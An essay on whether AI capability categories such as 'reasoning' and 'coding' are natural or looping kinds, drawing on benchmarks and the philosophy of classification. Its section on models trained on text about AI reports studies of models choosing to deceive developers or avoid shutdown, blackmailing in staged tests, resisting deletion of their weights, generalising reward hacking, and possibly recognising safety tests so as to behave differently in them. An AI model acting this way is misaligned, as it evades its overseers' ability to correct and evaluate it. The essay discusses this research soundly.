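In 2022, researchers found that models solved more multi-step problems, such as arithmetic word problems, when the prompt told them to think step by step. People then began to use "reasoning" for the written steps as well as for the problems. A new prompting technique caused this revision. It left the model unchanged, so training toward the category could not have been the immediate cause.

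The next revision came with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, when "reasoning" became a label for models. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes o1 as the first "reasoning model", a model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers used reinforcement learning to teach such models to try an approach, notice mistakes and start again.

Testing firms now treat models differently depending on whether they are labeled "reasoning" models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* normally limits a non-reasoning model to 16,384 tokens of output but allows a reasoning model as many as its developer permits. It also usually sets a different level of randomness in word choice for each type. A model's label can therefore affect its score even if the model itself stays the same.

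Reasoning models are the strongest case for a looping effect in the history of either term. Developers trained models on problems that people already classed as reasoning, the models acquired a recognisable way of working, and people changed their use of "reasoning" to describe it. DeepSeek sorted its training data under the heading "reasoning".

Two facts weaken the case. DeepSeek needed tasks with checkable answers, so it might have trained its model the same way under any other name. Writing out steps was also already known to work. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024), which shows that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they have to answer at once. This advantage gave developers a reason to train models to write out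 steps, whatever they called it.

Probably the technique suggested the new meaning, and training gave people a reason to adopt the term "reasoning model" by making step-by-step work a lasting feature of many models. This is at least a partial loop, though it is uncertain how much the category itself contributed.

Tests with fixed questions have a simpler history. New ones were introduced mainly because older ones had become too easy. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists MMLU (2020), GPQA (2023), MMLU-Pro (2024) and Humanity's Last Exam (2025) as successive tests of reasoning. Scale AI, which built the last of these with the Center for AI Safety, explains that models had done too well on MMLU and GPQA for those tests to be useful.

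However, these tests also measure knowledge, and in 2023 Google called MMLU a test of "general" capability. The version of Humanity's Last Exam that Artificial Analysis now uses has 500 questions for reasoning and 500 for knowledge. This split narrows the meaning of "reasoning" on this test, because remembering a fact no longer counts as reasoning.

Elsewhere the word "reasoning" has become so broad that it distinguishes very little. Of the eleven indexes that Artificial Analysis tags by topic, ten are tagged "Reasoning", including those for coding, law and finance. In October 2026 it renamed its "Scientific Reasoning" category "Science".

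The firm dropped "Reasoning" from the name in the same update that renamed "Agents" as "Knowledge Work". The new names describe fields of work instead of how a model works or what type of system it is. This looks like a general decision to name categories after what customers want done, rather than a looping effect in which the firm dropped "Reasoning" because nearly all leading models had learned to reason.

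### Judging models by an older notion of reasoning

Some philosophers have not accepted the new meaning. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) judge language models against the standard of abduction, which means inferring a possible cause from an effect. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn might infer that it has rained. A stronger form, called inference to the best explanation, involves comparing several explanations and accepting the one that best explains the evidence.

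Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car will not start on a cold morning. A model might mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then choose the battery. A mechanic might give the same answer. They argue that the model is reproducing a pattern from explanations people have written, without understanding cars or checking whether the explanation is true. They allow that models can suggest useful hypotheses, but leave the testing to people.

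Floridi and colleagues argue that a higher benchmark score is not enough to show that a model reasons. They suggest that a model that does well on a puzzle may have learned from similar examples, and they expect it to struggle if someone changes the puzzle in an unfamiliar way. Their notion of reasoning comes from philosophical work much older than language models, so AI benchmarks have not reshaped it.

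Much of Floridi and colleagues' evidence is older than the models their conclusion covers. Several of the failures they describe come from studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released before o1, so those studies cannot settle what reasoning models do. Their point about verification is stronger, because a model that checks its own text has still not examined what the text describes. A coding agent can run its program and see whether it works, but they would credit that check to the added tools, not the language model.

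Kempt and Lavie draw the opposite conclusion from reasoning models. They accept that these models lack human understanding and make mistakes that common sense would prevent. But they argue that a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests its ideas and corrects them is performing a form of reasoning. They think people should ask whether the process reaches a human level rather than whether it is human-like. They call on philosophers to reconsider what reasoning is because of what the models can now do.

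That proposal resembles the last stage of a looping effect, in which the concept is revised. It could also reflect a discovery about reasoning. Kempt and Lavie report that many people believed human-level reasoning required a grasp of symbols, and they think the new models have shown that belief to be wrong for many tasks. If so, a belief about reasoning has been corrected and the word doesn't need a new meaning, just as "swan" didn't need one when biologists learned that some swans are black.

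The revision of "reasoning" is not yet complete. A company that advertises a reasoning model may mean only that the model writes out its intermediate steps. Floridi and colleagues could accept that claim and still deny that the model reasons. A buyer who does not know which sense a speaker means could easily mistake a description of the model's output for a promise about its judgment.

### If the industry had chosen other names

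Khalidi considered how patients might have differed if psychiatrists had used another concept. Asking how AI systems might have differed under other capability categories can help separate the groupings that depend on those categories from the ones that would have appeared anyway.

Suppose that around 2020 the AI industry had sorted its tests by type of job, into office work, technical support, tutoring and translation. Nobody would have published a score for "reasoning" or "coding". Developers would have had the same networks, computers and internet text as they did in reality, but they would have competed on tests in these four categories.

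Step-by-step work would very probably still have appeared. Tutoring includes mathematics homework, and technical support includes finding out why a machine has failed. Someone would have asked a model to write out its steps, and the answers would have improved for the same reasons they did in 2022. Developers would then have trained models to work this way, and people would eventually have needed a name for it.

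Even if the headings had been tutoring and technical support, models would probably have improved at mathematics problems and short programs together. Developers would have noticed that a program can check a sum or a short script far more easily than it can judge a reply to an angry customer, and would have used both for reinforcement learning. Training on one often improves the other, at least in Qwen models, and the names of the headings should not affect that. The two skills would have remained split between tutoring and technical support until somebody recognised that they belonged together.

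A narrow category of programming would have had a good chance of emerging too, because programmers would have paid for help whatever the industry called it, but its boundary might have been different. Without the heading "Coding", few people would have thought to average a model's score for repairing software with its scores for processing medical claims and transcribing music.

The broad category of reasoning tasks seems least likely to have appeared. A staffing agency would have little reason to group logic puzzles, expert questions and complex charts together. Training on mathematics also does little to improve performance on zebra puzzles, so developers would not have found the connection by accident. Models would probably not have become unusually good at fixing bugs in the 12 projects behind SWE-bench either.

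The thought experiment is limited because it changes only the AI industry's labels. People had already divided knowledge into school subjects and work into occupations, and the internet text that models learn from reflects those divisions. If mathematics and programming form separate groups in a model, that may be because people wrote about them separately.

The industry still does not follow a single scheme. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* treats reasoning, coding and mathematics as three separate categories, while DeepSeek put mathematics and programming under reasoning. Researchers could turn this disagreement into an experiment by giving two teams copies of the same network and equal computing power. One team would choose its training tasks under the usual headings and the other under the staffing agency's. Skills that improved together in both models would form a group that does not depend on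 either set of labels.

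## Models trained on text about models

A category such as "coding" can also influence a language model even if no developer chooses training tasks to match it. Pretraining text includes news stories, research papers and online arguments about what AI systems are like and what they can do. A model trained on this text may come to behave as the text describes.

People can change when they learn how others describe them, and Hacking often tied looping to this awareness. If looping requires awareness, a language model could take part in a loop only if it were aware of how people classify it.

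### Does a loop need awareness?

In 1986 Mary Douglas argued that microbes respond to classification much as people do. When people classify microbes as harmful and try to kill them, the microbes mutate, and people have to revise their classification. She suggested that the real difference might be that living things outside human society change to escape their labels, while people change to fit theirs, hoping for relief or some other advantage. Hacking gave what he called a "simple-minded" reply, that the changes in microbes are not caused by awareness of what people are doing to them.

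This reply fits poorly with some of Hacking's own cases. As Khalidi points out, Hacking wrote that women refugees who speak no English may still acquire the characteristics of women refugees because others classify them that way. A woman who has never heard the term might still learn which answers at an interview get her family a place to live. Hacking's examples also included children with autism. Young children cannot reflect on a diagnosis, and he accepted that infants give no "self-conscious feedback". But he thought a loop could involve a larger unit such as the family. Parents who read about a diagnosis may treat their child differently, and the child may change in response.

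Khalidi concludes that awareness can make a loop faster but is not necessary for one. Those classified do not have to be aware of the concept itself, because many patients with multiple personality did not need to know about the diagnosis. If a sense of how others treat them is enough, dogs in training have that too. If only the classifiers have to be aware, the requirement excludes nothing, because somebody always has to apply the category.

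If Hacking defined looping as a process that involves awareness, his claim that only people loop would be true by definition. His more interesting 1999 description of interactive kinds covers classifications that, when known "by people or by those around them", change how individuals "experience themselves". A child could therefore qualify if only the parents knew the classification, but a language model could not qualify unless it has experiences. Someone who uses a capability category to make predictions does not need to settle whether models have experiences, because old findings may no longer hold if the classification changes how models behave.

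### How a description reaches a model

Text about language models can change them directly, even if they are not conscious, because they learn from text. By contrast, Hacking noted that words cannot kill a tuberculosis bacillus. Suppose that many articles say language models are bad at arithmetic. A network that learns to predict these articles also learns to associate language models with arithmetic errors. If a prompt then casts the network as an AI assistant and includes a sum, the network may produce an apology or a wrong answer.

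The model does have to apply the description to itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the actor Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. If he read in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needed daily medication, he would not look for the medicine until he suspected that he was Brad Pitt. An instruction such as "You are an AI assistant" might be enough for a language model to make the connection.

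The descriptions of models in a model's training data are usually out of date. People mostly write about a model after its release, so the text can affect only later models.

Models also seem to learn about AI in general rather than about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports nine evaluations in which models describing their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. Fine-tuning models on records of their behaviour improved their self-descriptions only narrowly and also changed the behaviour they were supposed to describe.

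In *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, Beyer (2025) argues that language models take part in loops directly, both by classifying and by being classified. The argument concerns categories such as AI companions and virtual therapists, and it relies on models' public behavior, not on claims about their inner states. Language models now write some of the text about AI that researchers use to train other models.

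In 2025, Anthropic found that text about AI had unintentionally affected one of its models. When prompted in a particular format, an early version of Claude Opus 4 answered "How are you?" by first listing supposed goals, such as dismissing concerns about animal welfare. The goals came from a fictional scenario in one of Anthropic's published experiments. About 150,000 transcripts from that experiment had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Anthropic thinks the transcripts are very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more broadly, but it could no longer rely on tests of this model that were related to the experiment.

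### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description without seeing any examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. They then asked the model to answer an English question as Pangolin. The prompt did not mention German, so the model had to use what it had learned from the description.

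When the training text only repeated the same sentences, the model almost always failed. Once paraphrases made up a tenth of the text, it did better than an untrained model, which succeeded 2% of the time. Larger models did better still. Public discussion of AI repeats the same claims in many wordings, so it may be well suited to producing this effect. Berglund and colleagues warned that published descriptions of safety tests could also help a model recognise a test and behave differently in it.

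A description can also make later training more effective. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots. When they then trained it step by step to behave like one of these chatbots, it showed more of that chatbot's characteristic behaviour than it did without the descriptions.

### Effects on conduct

The most direct evidence about ordinary text on AI comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four networks, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed mainly in their training text about AI. They gave each network 4,174 situations and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For two of the networks, they added invented documents about AI systems in similar situations, which made up about 1%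 of the training text. They wrote no documents for 1,503 of the situations, to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each network chose the misaligned action, in per cent.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
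| Ordinary amount, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The first two rows matter most here because they compare training on text that people really wrote with training on almost none of it. Removing most of that text reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points. But the filter also removed text about hostile non-human characters, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. They trained only one network for each row, so some of the difference may be chance.

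Adding documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and only on questions that matched the documents. After all four networks had the same posttraining, the one trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what a self-fulfilling description would produce. The benefit of documents about good behaviour lasted through posttraining. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the network trained on documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the network trained on ordinary text.

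*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes misconduct by Anthropic's models in staged tests, such as blackmail, largely to expectations about AI that the models picked up in pretraining, probably from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model relied more on its general idea of an AI when the prompt did not identify it as Claude.

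Descriptions that express no preferences can also change a model's choices. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on 1,200 short dialogues stating that the model is its weights and ends when they no longer exist anywhere. The models then rejected a proposal to replace their weights and delete every copy 45 percentage points more often than before. But if an identical copy would continue running, they agreed to their own shutdown 74% of the time, up from 47%. Their choices therefore reflected the content of the description rather than a general resistance to change. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what a model would do with real control over its weights.

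Descriptions do not always override other training. A model that learns to exploit flaws in its tasks, known as reward hacking, may also misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to limit this effect. Researchers trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

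### Effects on the use of an ability

A model can have an ability without using it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained one version on reactions written from the perspective of someone who believes they are incapable, and another on reactions to the same events from the perspective of someone who believes they are capable. Neither set contained factual questions.

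Wu and colleagues then gave both versions factual questions with "I don't know" as an option. The "incapable" version chose that option between 2.7 and 5.6 times as often as the other, even on questions that both could answer. Without that option, the two versions' accuracy differed by no more than 2.2 percentage points, so the training had changed how often the model gave an answer but had hardly changed its ability to answer correctly.

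A test score can hide this distinction. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it says "I don't know" to 5% of those 60, it scores 57, and if it does so for 20%, it scores 48. A buyer might mistake the nine-point drop for a loss of knowledge, though it would disappear if the tester required an answer to every question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another way to look for a hidden ability, which is to check whether a model that cannot reply in the required format still assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

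Most public text about AI describes it from outside, but Wu and colleagues mainly trained models on first-person replies. They also presented the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam. In one Llama model, this shifted answers to a questionnaire about the model's own beliefs by 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 for first-person replies. Descriptions of others can therefore affect a model too, but Sam was a person, and the reactions were not about language models or their skills.

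Telling a model that it is good at something does not reliably improve its performance. According to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), prompts that cast a model as an expert lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%. Shorter versions of the prompt did less harm, so the extra text rather than the claim of expertise may have caused the drop. The model still had the knowledge, because a prompt does not change a model's weights.

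*Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) found that encouraging prompts fairly consistently raised models' ratings of their own ability, while the effect of critical prompts depended on the wording. However, a higher self-rating is not evidence of better answers.

### Effects on the ability itself

The evidence that descriptions change an ability itself is weak. None of these experiments trained a model on text saying that language models are good or bad at a particular task and then measured how well it did that task.

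Tice and colleagues' results are weak evidence that any direct effect is small. After posttraining, the network trained on little text about AI averaged 48% across seven ability benchmarks, and the network trained on ordinary text averaged 49%. The two networks scored the same on MMLU and on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. But both networks were small, and the text the filter removed may have contained little about the skills the benchmarks test.

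A better experiment would train one copy of a network on articles claiming that language models write spreadsheet formulas well, and another copy on articles claiming that they write them badly. Neither set of articles would contain any formulas. Researchers would then test both copies with and without the option to decline. If the scores differed only when the copies could decline, the articles would have changed whether the copies used the ability, but not the ability itself.

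Even so, a tendency to decline questions could affect what a model learns later. In DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning, a model generates 16 responses to each question and learns nothing from them if they all fail. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts would succeed. If it attempts the question every time, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If articles had made the model decline nine times out of ten, only 1% of its responses would succeed, and the chance would fall to 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The model would then learn from far fewer questions, so a description that at first changed only how often it tried could eventually leave it less capable. Nobody has yet shown this happening with a capability category, and developers could prevent it by rewarding models for trying.

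## Whether an interactive kind can also be a natural kind

Developers choose some of their training tasks because of headings such as "coding", and their models change as a result. One might conclude from this that "coding" cannot be a natural kind:

1. A natural kind does not depend on how people classify things.
2. The cluster of skills called "coding" depends on how people classify things.
3. Therefore "coding" is not a natural kind.

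The independence requirement has some appeal. People usually credit the surveyor when a map matches the land, but the match would show no surveying skill if the surveyor had bulldozed the hills to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* describes this as a worry about "direction of fit". In successful inquiry, theories should fit the world, but here the world comes to fit the theories. Still, hikers could use the map to cross the bulldozed hills. Similarly, a buyer could use a capability category to predict what a model will do, even if the model had been shaped to fit the category.

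### Kinds that people made

Khalidi argues that the independence requirement excludes too much. It would admit boron, hydrochloric acid and wolves as real kinds but exclude roentgenium, polystyrene and dogs, which exist because of what people thought and did. Yet chemists study polystyrene in the same way as hydrochloric acid, and can predict its behaviour just as well.

A realist might try to count polystyrene and dogs as natural kinds but exclude kinds such as multiple personality. Khalidi considers four ways to do this and rejects them all. He agrees that nature limits what people can create more in chemistry than in psychiatry, since nobody could make a stable element with 120 protons and 10 neutrons. But he thinks this is a matter of degree, with no principled place to draw a line. Drawing the line by how deliberately people create a kind would put it in the wrong place, because breeders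 planned triticale, a cross between wheat and rye, far more deliberately than anyone planned the kind "child abuse".

Dogs keep changing in response to people. Polystyrene does not, but it still owes its existence to them. A final objection is that polystyrene could have formed by chance and dogs could have evolved without breeders, whereas there could be no child abusers without human beings. Khalidi replies that if real kinds had to be able to exist without human beings, every human kind would be unreal by definition, so applying this standard would be trivial.

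Coding is closer to chemistry than to psychiatry in that developers who choose to train models for it still cannot decide which programs will run.

### Causing a kind and constituting it

Khalidi allows that realists might accept kinds that human minds cause but reject kinds that human minds constitute, where being a member consists partly in being treated as one. He warns that someone would have to spell out the difference, and notes that Boyd draws a similar distinction without elaborating on it.

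One way to test whether a category depends on people recognizing it is to imagine that everyone forgot it overnight and ask what would be different in the morning. If people forgot the category of money, banknotes would be only paper, because being money consists partly in being accepted as money. If they forgot the category of golden retriever, the dogs would be the same. Human activities can also be independent of recognition in this way. Khalidi quotes the philosopher Amie Thomasson, who points out that an economy can be in recession even if nobody thinks it is.

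If everyone forgot the category of coding, models' weights would stay the same, and a model that could repair payroll software could still repair it. The ability therefore does not consist in being classified. Forgetting the category might still have a causal effect on next year's models, because developers would choose other training tasks, just as retrievers would gradually change if breeders forgot the breed.

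Some facts about coding consist partly in people's decisions, including which tasks count as coding. Boyd expects many categories to be mixed in this way. The definition of "gene" should leave little to convention, while that of "fish fork" should be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State is in between, because it requires consent, a psychological matter, but the law also specifies who counts as a properly ordained member of the clergy. Coding is mixed too, because testers decide whether writing a program to transcribe music counts as coding, but not whether the program runs.

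Vesterinen (2020), in *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect*, uses a related argument against the view that classification constitutes kinds of people. The label "multiple personality" and the beliefs attached to it do not make someone a multiple in the way that collective acceptance makes a banknote money. The kind also includes patterns of behaviour. Researchers have to investigate what produced those patterns, and there would be little to investigate if the kind were only the label.

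The argument that "coding" is not a natural kind therefore uses "depend" in two senses. Its premises are that natural kinds do not depend on classification and that the ability to code does. If "depend" means "consist in", the first premise is plausible but the second is false, because the ability to code does not consist in classification. If it means "be caused by", the second premise is true to some extent but the first is false, because classification is also among the causes of dogs and polystyrene, which are natural kinds.

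Khalidi suggests that philosophers should count as real any kind that people need for explanation, prediction and induction, unless someone finds a better criterion. On that view, "coding" qualifies if it supports good predictions, whatever its origin. The remaining question is whether feedback makes those predictions unreliable.

### Feedback that keeps a category stable

Ron Mallon thinks feedback can make predictions more reliable. In *The Construction of Human Kinds*, he treats socially constructed kinds as real and sometimes stable products of how people think about one another. His account begins with social roles. According to *The Social Construction of Real Human Kinds* (Tsou, 2017), a social role exists when a term picks out a category of people and the beliefs attached to the term are common knowledge in the community.

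A role can then become entrenched when people act as others expect, others treat them accordingly, and institutions build the role into their rules or even the landscape, as with residential segregation in the United States. Mallon argues that an entrenched role could be the homeostatic mechanism of a property cluster. He suggests that constructed categories could support predictions in this way, and leaves it to research to show which ones do.

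Tsou lists four influences that Mallon identifies on the stability of human categories. Researchers may get closer to the truth, or their work may make the social world conform to their theories, and both favour stability. The social world may also change for other reasons, or researchers' work may make it depart from their theories, and both reduce stability. All four have counterparts in AI. Testers correct faulty benchmarks and developers train models to fit the categories, but new training methods appear and models sometimes learn to pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure.

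Tsou, in *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, objects that Mallon has explained only transitory predictions. He sets aside predictions that follow from a definition, such as that widows are women. Schizophrenia supports predictions beyond its definition, because doctors can expect drugs that block dopamine to relieve its psychotic symptoms. Hysteria was also a widely recognised role in late nineteenth-century France, but the diagnosis had virtually disappeared by the 1980s. Tsou concludes that a category supports robust predictions only if it picks out at least some intrinsic, biological properties.

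The sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner suggested caste in India as a counterexample, because people have long been able to predict that members of higher castes tend to be wealthier. Tsou replies that this prediction has held only because of rules and customs such as job discrimination, and would fail if those rules and customs changed.

Tsou's argument explicitly relies on biology changing more slowly than culture. Language models have no such slow-changing part. A model's weights are intrinsic to it, but its developer may replace the model within months. The habit of training on checkable programming problems has already outlasted many models. An industry-wide habit could therefore be a better guide to later models than a mechanism inside one network, though the mechanism is more useful for predicting how a particular model will do on an unfamiliar task.

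If feedback has this much influence, researchers can study it like any other cause. In *Looping kinds and social mechanisms*, Kuorikoski and Reijula (2012) deny that looping effects justify separating the methods of the human and natural sciences. They explain looping through the mechanisms that produce it. According to Vesterinen, they argue that knowing the mechanism, and not only the pattern, lets researchers infer what would happen in other circumstances. Hauswald (2016), in *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds*, likewise treats interactive kinds as changing clusters of properties with underlying causes.

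Vesterinen distinguishes congruent feedback, which makes a classification and the things it classifies match, from incongruent feedback, which produces mismatches. For example, an anthropological study led by Tanya Luhrmann found that people with schizophrenia in the United States heard much harsher voices than those in Ghana and India, where the voices could be playful or give guidance. Vesterinen thinks expectations may be part of the reason, since Americans tend to see the diagnosis as chronic and devastating, whereas patients and families in Ghana and India rarely know or remember it. If so, the feedback in the United States is congruent, because the diagnosis helps to produce the kind of suffering that people associate with it.

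Exporting a diagnosis can change both the diagnosis and the people it describes. In Japan, people did not commonly treat the moods that Western doctors call depression as an illness until the diagnosis arrived at the end of the 1990s. It then changed patients in unpredictable ways, and the idea of depression changed further in response.

Vesterinen therefore thinks researchers should state where an explanation applies. An account of the harsh voices might cover the United States during a particular period, and it would be deeper if it also explained how the voices would change if expectations did. An explanation of coding scores could have similar limits. It might apply to short Python repairs by models trained on simulated software projects, but not to repairs by a model with different training.

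Feedback can also stop when people learn about it. If buyers found out that a coding score mostly reflected practice on one benchmark, developers would have less reason to train for that benchmark, and the pattern might disappear. Vesterinen notes that awareness alone is not always enough, because many social categories are firmly built into people's surroundings.

### Why a stable category can still mislead

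Laimann argues that stability is not enough, because stabilising feedback is harder to notice than feedback that makes people stop fitting a category. If a category makes people fit it better, experts may take the improved fit as evidence that they were right. Her main example is the belief that women and men naturally differ in character and ability. Societies raised girls and boys according to this belief, which produced some of the expected differences, and scientists then cited those differences in support of it. The scientists' predictions worked only where people raised children in the same way.

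Mallon thinks that researchers can know about a changing kind if their theories improve faster than its members change. Laimann calls this the "hare-and-tortoise" account and finds it too simple. In some strains, a single bacterium can grow within thirty hours into a population in which every letter of the genome has mutated thirty times. Biologists still understand bacteria well, because they can apply what they know about other organisms and grow pure strains in a laboratory. Conversely, the slow change of horses and birds may have delayed the discovery of evolution. Dogs will probably look very different in 200 years, but "dog" is a natural kind today because biologists understand how breeding changes dogs.

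Many human categories are harder to understand because they are what Laimann calls hybrid kinds. They combine a base kind, which the official definition describes, with a status that people acquire when others recognise them as members. Being unemployed means being available for work without having any, but it also carries a stigma. Researchers studying the poor health of unemployed people had mostly looked at causes such as lack of money or daily structure, but in 2015 O'Donnell and colleagues found evidence that stigma harms health too.

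"Reasoning model" could be a hybrid kind. The base kind is a model whose developer trained it to work through problems in writing, and the status is how testers and customers treat a model with that label. Artificial Analysis, for example, allows these models longer answers. If longer answers raise scores, the status explains part of the score difference between reasoning models and other models, and anyone who compared only the scores would attribute the whole difference to training.

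Laimann thinks statuses are hard to study because they work in several ways at once. Someone labeled a criminal may resolve to obey the law, but employers may also turn him away, which makes crime more tempting. A model's reputation for coding could likewise lead its developer to spend more on programming tasks, which would improve the model, and lead testers to write harder tests, which would lower its score. Statuses also differ between settings and change over time. Historians can suggest why the Stonewall riots of 1969 led to the gay liberation movement, but they cannot rerun the events to test their explanations.

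Language models also complicate Allen's contrast between people, who can fake the properties of a kind, and other things, because a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers appears to have a skill it may lack, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

In some ways, AI researchers have an easier task than sociologists. They can train two copies of a network that differ only in their training tasks, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice, once with a label and once without. The main obstacle is secrecy, because outsiders usually do not know what the best-known models were trained on. They may therefore mistake a stable pattern for a deep one, as scientists did with differences between women and men.

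### Could shared training be the mechanism?

A group can be a real kind because its members went through the same training. *Real Kinds in Real Time* gives the example of military drone operators, who have high rates of exhaustion and burnout and suffer from switching every day between combat and civilian life. Their training and unusual working conditions explain why they resemble one another. Shared training might make a capability a real kind in the same way, and Boyd's view allows this because he holds that the mechanisms behind a kind can lie outside its members.

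An extreme case shows how much such a mechanism could help with prediction. Suppose a benchmark combines four unrelated tasks: reading knitting charts, predicting tides, scanning Latin verse and answering questions about parking law. Testers call the combination "quadwork". Buyers compare quadwork scores, so every developer trains on all four tasks, and the average score on each rises from 20% to 80%. Developers who train harder do better on all four.

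Quadwork would support some good predictions. Someone who saw a model's scores on knitting, tides and verse could estimate its score on parking law. Someone who had tested only one company's models could expect the same pattern in other companies' models, and in next year's models if developers kept up the training. The four skills would cluster because of shared training. A historian would even need the category to explain why language models had suddenly become good at Latin verse.

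But the category would not help anyone predict how a model would do on a new type of task. A model that was good at quadwork might also be good at crochet patterns, but only because it had learned to read knitting charts. Its skill with tides and parking law would be irrelevant. The only way to tell which other tasks count as quadwork is to ask the testers. A high score would be some evidence that the developer follows popular benchmarks, and therefore that the model might do well on others. But that prediction is about the company's habits, and would not help a buyer whose task is on no benchmark.

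Researchers could distinguish quadwork from a more useful cluster by leaving one task out of the training. They would train one copy of a network on the whole bundle and another on everything except, say, parking law, then test both on parking law and calculate

carry-over = (score with the task left out − score before training) ÷ (score with the whole bundle − score before training).

For quadwork, the copy that never practised parking law would still score 20% on it, so the carry-over would be (20 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0. Suppose researchers also trained a copy on coding but left out long repairs. If its score on long repairs still rose from 20% to 60%, compared with 80% after the full training, the carry-over would be (60 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or about 0.67.

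They would also need a control copy with the same amount of training on unrelated tasks, because any further training might help a little. If the control copy scored 30%, they should use 30 as the starting score, and the carry-over would be (60 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.6.

Shared training can thus be a homeostatic mechanism, but by itself it justifies predictions only about the tasks that developers train on. A company with unusual payroll software also needs the effects of training to carry over to other tasks. The transfer experiments suggest that mathematics and short programs benefit more from this carry-over than logic puzzles do.

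### What each combination allows people to infer

A category can be clustered, looping, both or neither. In the table below, a category is clustered only if skill at some of its tasks carries over to others, so quadwork is not clustered even though its scores rise together. A category loops only if models have changed in response to it and those changes have led people to revise what it means. The entries describe what each category adds beyond the general tendency of better models to do better at everything.

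| Combination | To new tasks | To other developers' models | To later models | Likely members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered, not looping | Yes, if they are similar in type and difficulty | Yes, if those models' skills are connected in the same way | Yes, until a change in training breaks the connection | Competition mathematics; "coding" |
| Clustered, looping | Yes, under the category's current meaning | Yes, if their developers trained for the same version of the category | Only after checking that the meaning is the same | "Reasoning" as a way of working |
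| Not clustered, not looping | No, only to new examples of the same tasks | Only on tasks those developers also train on | Only while developers keep training on those tasks | "Reasoning" as a heading for tasks; quadwork |
| Not clustered, looping | No | Only on tasks those developers also train on | No, because the heading may come to cover unrelated tasks | No clear case |

Predictions about later models can fail even in the top row. A new training method could be a tipping point of the kind Serpico and Guala describe. It could change how models develop, and old connections between skills might then no longer hold.

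Among narrow skills, competition mathematics with short numerical answers fits the top row best. The skills are moderately likely to cluster, as DeepSeek's matching gains on the two contests suggest. It is more certain that the category does not loop. Developers train heavily for these contests, but the organisers write them for school students, and the standard for a correct answer has not changed. The predictions should not extend to written proofs, on which o3 did far worse in 2025.

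"Coding" belongs in the same row, but with less confidence. Its tasks are only slightly more likely than not to cluster, because transfer between programming tasks has been patchy and researchers have hardly tested whether training on short programs helps with long repairs, or the reverse. If a leave-one-out experiment found almost no carry-over, "coding" would move down to the row with quadwork. It is moderately likely that the category has not looped, because new uses explain most changes in its meaning, though the maintainers' standard may be an exception.

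"Reasoning" appears in two places in the table because people use the word for two different things. As a heading for tasks, it is very probably not clustered, since training on some of the tasks does little to improve performance on others. It probably has not looped either, because testers mostly replaced tests that had become too easy.

"Reasoning" is more plausibly a cluster when it means a way of working, though nobody has yet shown that behaviors such as verification and backtracking strengthen one another. The looping effect is the least certain part, because step-by-step prompting might have changed the word's meaning even if developers had never trained models to work that way.
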